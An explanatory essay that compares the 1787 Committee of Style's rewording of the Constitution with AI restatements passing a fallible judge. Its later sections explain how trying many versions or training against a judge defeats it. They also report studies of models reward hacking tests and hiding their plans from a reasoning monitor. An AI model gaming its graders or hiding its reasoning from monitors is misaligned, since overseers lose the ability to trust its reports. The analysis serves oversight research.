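Nobody could have missed the change when the committee replaced the list of thirteen states in the opening with "We, the People of the United States". The committee may have made the clause on House members negative only to match the qualifications for president, which the Convention had already agreed in negative form. The committee met on three days, so its other members had time to check Morris's work. Most delegates also wanted a strong national government, so Morris had less reason to deceive them than Treanor's account suggests.

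These are good reasons to doubt that Morris carried out a secret campaign. But if a restatement changes the meaning and nobody notices, the overseer has approved something by mistake, whatever the writer intended and however the majority would have voted. This could have happened with the impeachment clause. The delegates had added "against the United States" on the day they appointed the committee, and there is no record of anyone discussing its removal four days later. The law professor Cass Sunstein thinks the committee cut the phrase because it was redundant. Schwartz finds it unclear whether the change was a trick, but sees no evidence that most delegates would have opposed it.

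### Why did the delegates let the changes pass?

The delegates knew the subject, had argued over the articles for weeks, and had the new draft in print. Madison's notes, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Thursday September 13 Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*, record that the draft was taken up "in order to be compared with the articles" the delegates had sent to the committee.

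However, they may not have had a reliable copy of those articles. The last printed version dated from 6 August, and Schwartz counts 269 motions put to a vote between then and the committee's appointment. The secretary read motions aloud, and the delegates had to mark any changes on their own copies. Even the secretary's copy left out the clause on the general welfare. The historian Max Farrand reconstructed the "before" text that scholars now use and published it in 1911. Some of the differences that Treanor found could therefore come from gaps in the record.

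The scale of the rewriting also made comparison harder. The delegates were tired, and they spent part of the three days on other matters, including a proposed bill of rights. Thirteen of the 55 had stopped attending by the last month. They included some of the strongest opponents of a powerful national government, who had particular reason to point out a change, as taxpayers who lost money did in New Zealand.

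Alternatively, the delegates may have noticed the changes and accepted them. The draft had only about 4,500 words, and they could be attentive to single words. One clause had required escaped slaves to be returned to the person "justly claiming" their labour. The committee had removed "justly" and added that the slaves were "legally held". The delegates replaced "legally" because some thought it implied that slavery was morally right. They also discussed a new ban on state laws "altering or impairing" contracts and deleted "altering or".

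We can't tell from the surviving records how much they noticed. According to Concordia University Irvine's *Friday September 14 1787*, the secretary listed eighteen motions from that day but left out the wording of eight. Another entry records a motion to insert the word "enumeration" but not where it would go.

### How the Supreme Court has treated the changes

The U.S. Supreme Court has considered the committee's wording in four cases since 1969, and each time it has refused to treat a change of wording as a change in the law. In *Powell v. McCormack* (1969), the House of Representatives had excluded an elected member, Adam Clayton Powell. It argued that the negative wording of the membership clause let it add its own requirements. The Court replied that the committee had no authority to change the substance of what the Convention had agreed, and relied on the earlier text. It followed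 *Powell* in 1995, when it rejected Arkansas's attempt to limit how many terms its representatives could serve.

In *Nixon v. United States* (1993), Walter Nixon, a federal judge whom the Senate had removed from office, asked the courts to review his impeachment trial. The Constitution gives the Senate the "sole" power to try impeachments, but Nixon argued that "sole" should carry no weight because the committee had added it for style. This time the Court kept the committee's text and rejected his claim. It reasoned that "we must presume that the Committee did its job", so it had to treat the new wording as an accurate version of the old. In *Utah v. Evans* (2002), it used a similar presumption to hold that an "actual enumeration" did not rule out the statistical methods used in the census.

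Like the presumption of no change in *Fourco*, this approach removes much of the reward for hiding a change in ambiguous wording, because courts will read that wording to mean what the old text did. But it works only if the old text survives and everyone agrees that it was the approved one.

The Convention approved the articles, but the states that ratified the Constitution saw only the final version, and Madison's notes weren't published until 1840. If the ratifiers were the overseers, the committee's draft was part of the approved text and the earlier articles were only a discarded version. Justice Clarence Thomas took this position in his dissent in *Utah v. Evans*, and Treanor thinks it is right for anyone who interprets the Constitution by its original public meaning. Treanor also recommends that readers start by assuming that the committee's changes altered the meaning.

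### Why a low error rate may not help

Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of restatements that change the meaning, and that this rate was measured on honest mistakes. It may not hold for a restater who wants a particular result, because they can write several versions and use whichever one passes.

If the judge wrongly accepts each drifted version with probability q, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n versions passes is

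1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.05, the chance grows quickly. The table's last column compares it with the chance for an honest restater whose faithful versions each pass 95% of the time.

| Versions tried | Chance that a drifted version passes | How much likelier a faithful restater is to get a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 times |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 times |
| 14 | 51% | 2.0 times |
| 60 | 95% | 1.05 times |

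A pass on the first attempt is therefore strong evidence that a restatement is faithful. But if the overseer learns only that one of up to 60 versions passed, that is almost no evidence of faithfulness, because honest and dishonest restaters would both nearly always get at least one version to pass.

A more accurate judge delays this but doesn't prevent it. With q = 0.01, a restater needs about 300 versions to have a 95% chance of success, and with q = 0.001 about 3,000. That would be a lot of work for Morris, but an AI model can easily write 3,000 versions of a paragraph.

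A second judge helps if its errors are independent of the first judge's, but adds little if the two share the same weaknesses. If two judges with independent errors each accept 5% of drifted versions, both would accept only 0.25%, and the chance of at least one success in 60 attempts would be 14%.

A judge's errors are rarely independent. A judge may consistently catch changed numbers and miss changes of scope. Rewording a changed number 60 times would then achieve nothing, so the formula overstates the danger from a restater who wants only that change. It understates the danger from a restater who would accept any of several changes, because once that restater finds one the judge misses, the same kind of change will keep passing.

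Li and colleagues report that BEq+, the older test for equivalent mathematical statements, wrongly accepted only about 1% of ordinary non-equivalent pairs. But it accepted 54 of another 100, which the researchers had assembled to test how well programs inspect a proof. Since the pairs weren't chosen by a restater with something to gain, 54% isn't an estimate of how often a dishonest restater would succeed. It does show that a judge's low error rate on one set of drifted texts may not hold for another.

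Their own program, SemantEq-Eval, accepted none of the 100 pairs. That result can't rule out a small weakness, because a program that wrongly accepted 3% of such pairs would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 100. At a 3% error rate, a restater with 60 independent attempts would have an 84% chance of getting at least one accepted.

An overseer can limit the damage by counting attempts. If the judge records every version it rejects, the overseer can tell a pass on the fourteenth try from a pass on the first. The overseer should also let the judge's first verdict on each text stand, since an inconsistent judge might pass a text it had already rejected. Neither precaution works if the restater can test versions privately on a copy of the judge.

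### Training a model against a judge

Training can produce the same selection without anyone intending to deceive. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers also use judges as filters, keeping the accepted answers as examples for the next model. As with formalization in Lean, the model learns to write unfaithful restatements if the judge accepts them. Li and colleagues also point out the opposite problem, that penalizing a model for valid rewordings hinders its learning.

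These two problems can also make each other worse. Suppose 89% of a model's restatements are faithful, 10% contain drift that the judge usually catches, and 1% contain drift that it never catches. The judge accepts 80% of the faithful restatements, 5% of those with ordinary drift, and all of those with drift it never catches. After each round, developers retrain the model to reproduce the mix of restatements that the judge accepted.

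| Rounds of training | Faithful restatements | Drift the judge never catches | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 1% | 73% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% | 82% |
| 20 | 51% | 49% | 90% |
| 30 | 10% | 90% | 98% |

At first, training removes the ordinary drift and the model becomes slightly more faithful. But the judge accepts all of the undetected drift and rejects one in five faithful restatements, so the ratio of undetected drift to faithful restatements grows by a quarter every round. The judge's acceptance rate rises throughout, so developers who watched only that figure would think the model was still improving.

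In this example, the false alarms cause the damage. If the judge accepted every faithful restatement, undetected drift would have no advantage and would stay at about 1%. Real training is less simple, since some faithful restatements are hard to write and a model may find undetected drift easier. Still, a judge that rejects too many faithful restatements can push a model towards drift, even though a cautious overseer might think strictness is the safe choice.

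Developers could catch the problem by running a second, different judge on a sample of the results. If the first judge's acceptance rate rises while the second's falls, the model is probably learning the first judge's weaknesses. The second judge has to stay out of the training, because a model rewarded for satisfying both would be under pressure to find whatever both miss.

### Do models learn to please their graders?

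The best-known experiments concern computer code, which is judged by running tests. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and rewarded it when its code passed the tests. The model learned ways to pass without doing what the task required. It sometimes stated its plan openly in its written reasoning, and a second model that read this reasoning could often detect the behavior.

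The researchers then made the second model's verdict part of the reward. With a moderate amount of training, the model cheated less, so the early results would have looked encouraging, as in the invented example above. With more training, it continued to cheat at a significant rate but stopped revealing the plan in its reasoning. The second model had been a reliable monitor, but became less reliable once its verdict affected the reward.

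Other measurements suggest that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's o3 exploited scoring flaws in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks, but in fewer than 1% on a larger set of software tasks. METR suggested that this might be partly because the model could see the whole scoring program for the research tasks. These figures come from a finished model, so they can't show how much of the behaviour came from training, and o3 is now old.

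Both studies tested code, not restatements. A model that games a test suite might still summarize an instruction faithfully, particularly if its training never rewarded it for summaries. The risk is greatest where developers use a judge of meaning as the reward, as they now do for mathematical statements. The relevant error rate is then the judge's rate on the trained model's own output. A rate measured before training, or on a benchmark of other writers' mistakes, may be far too low.
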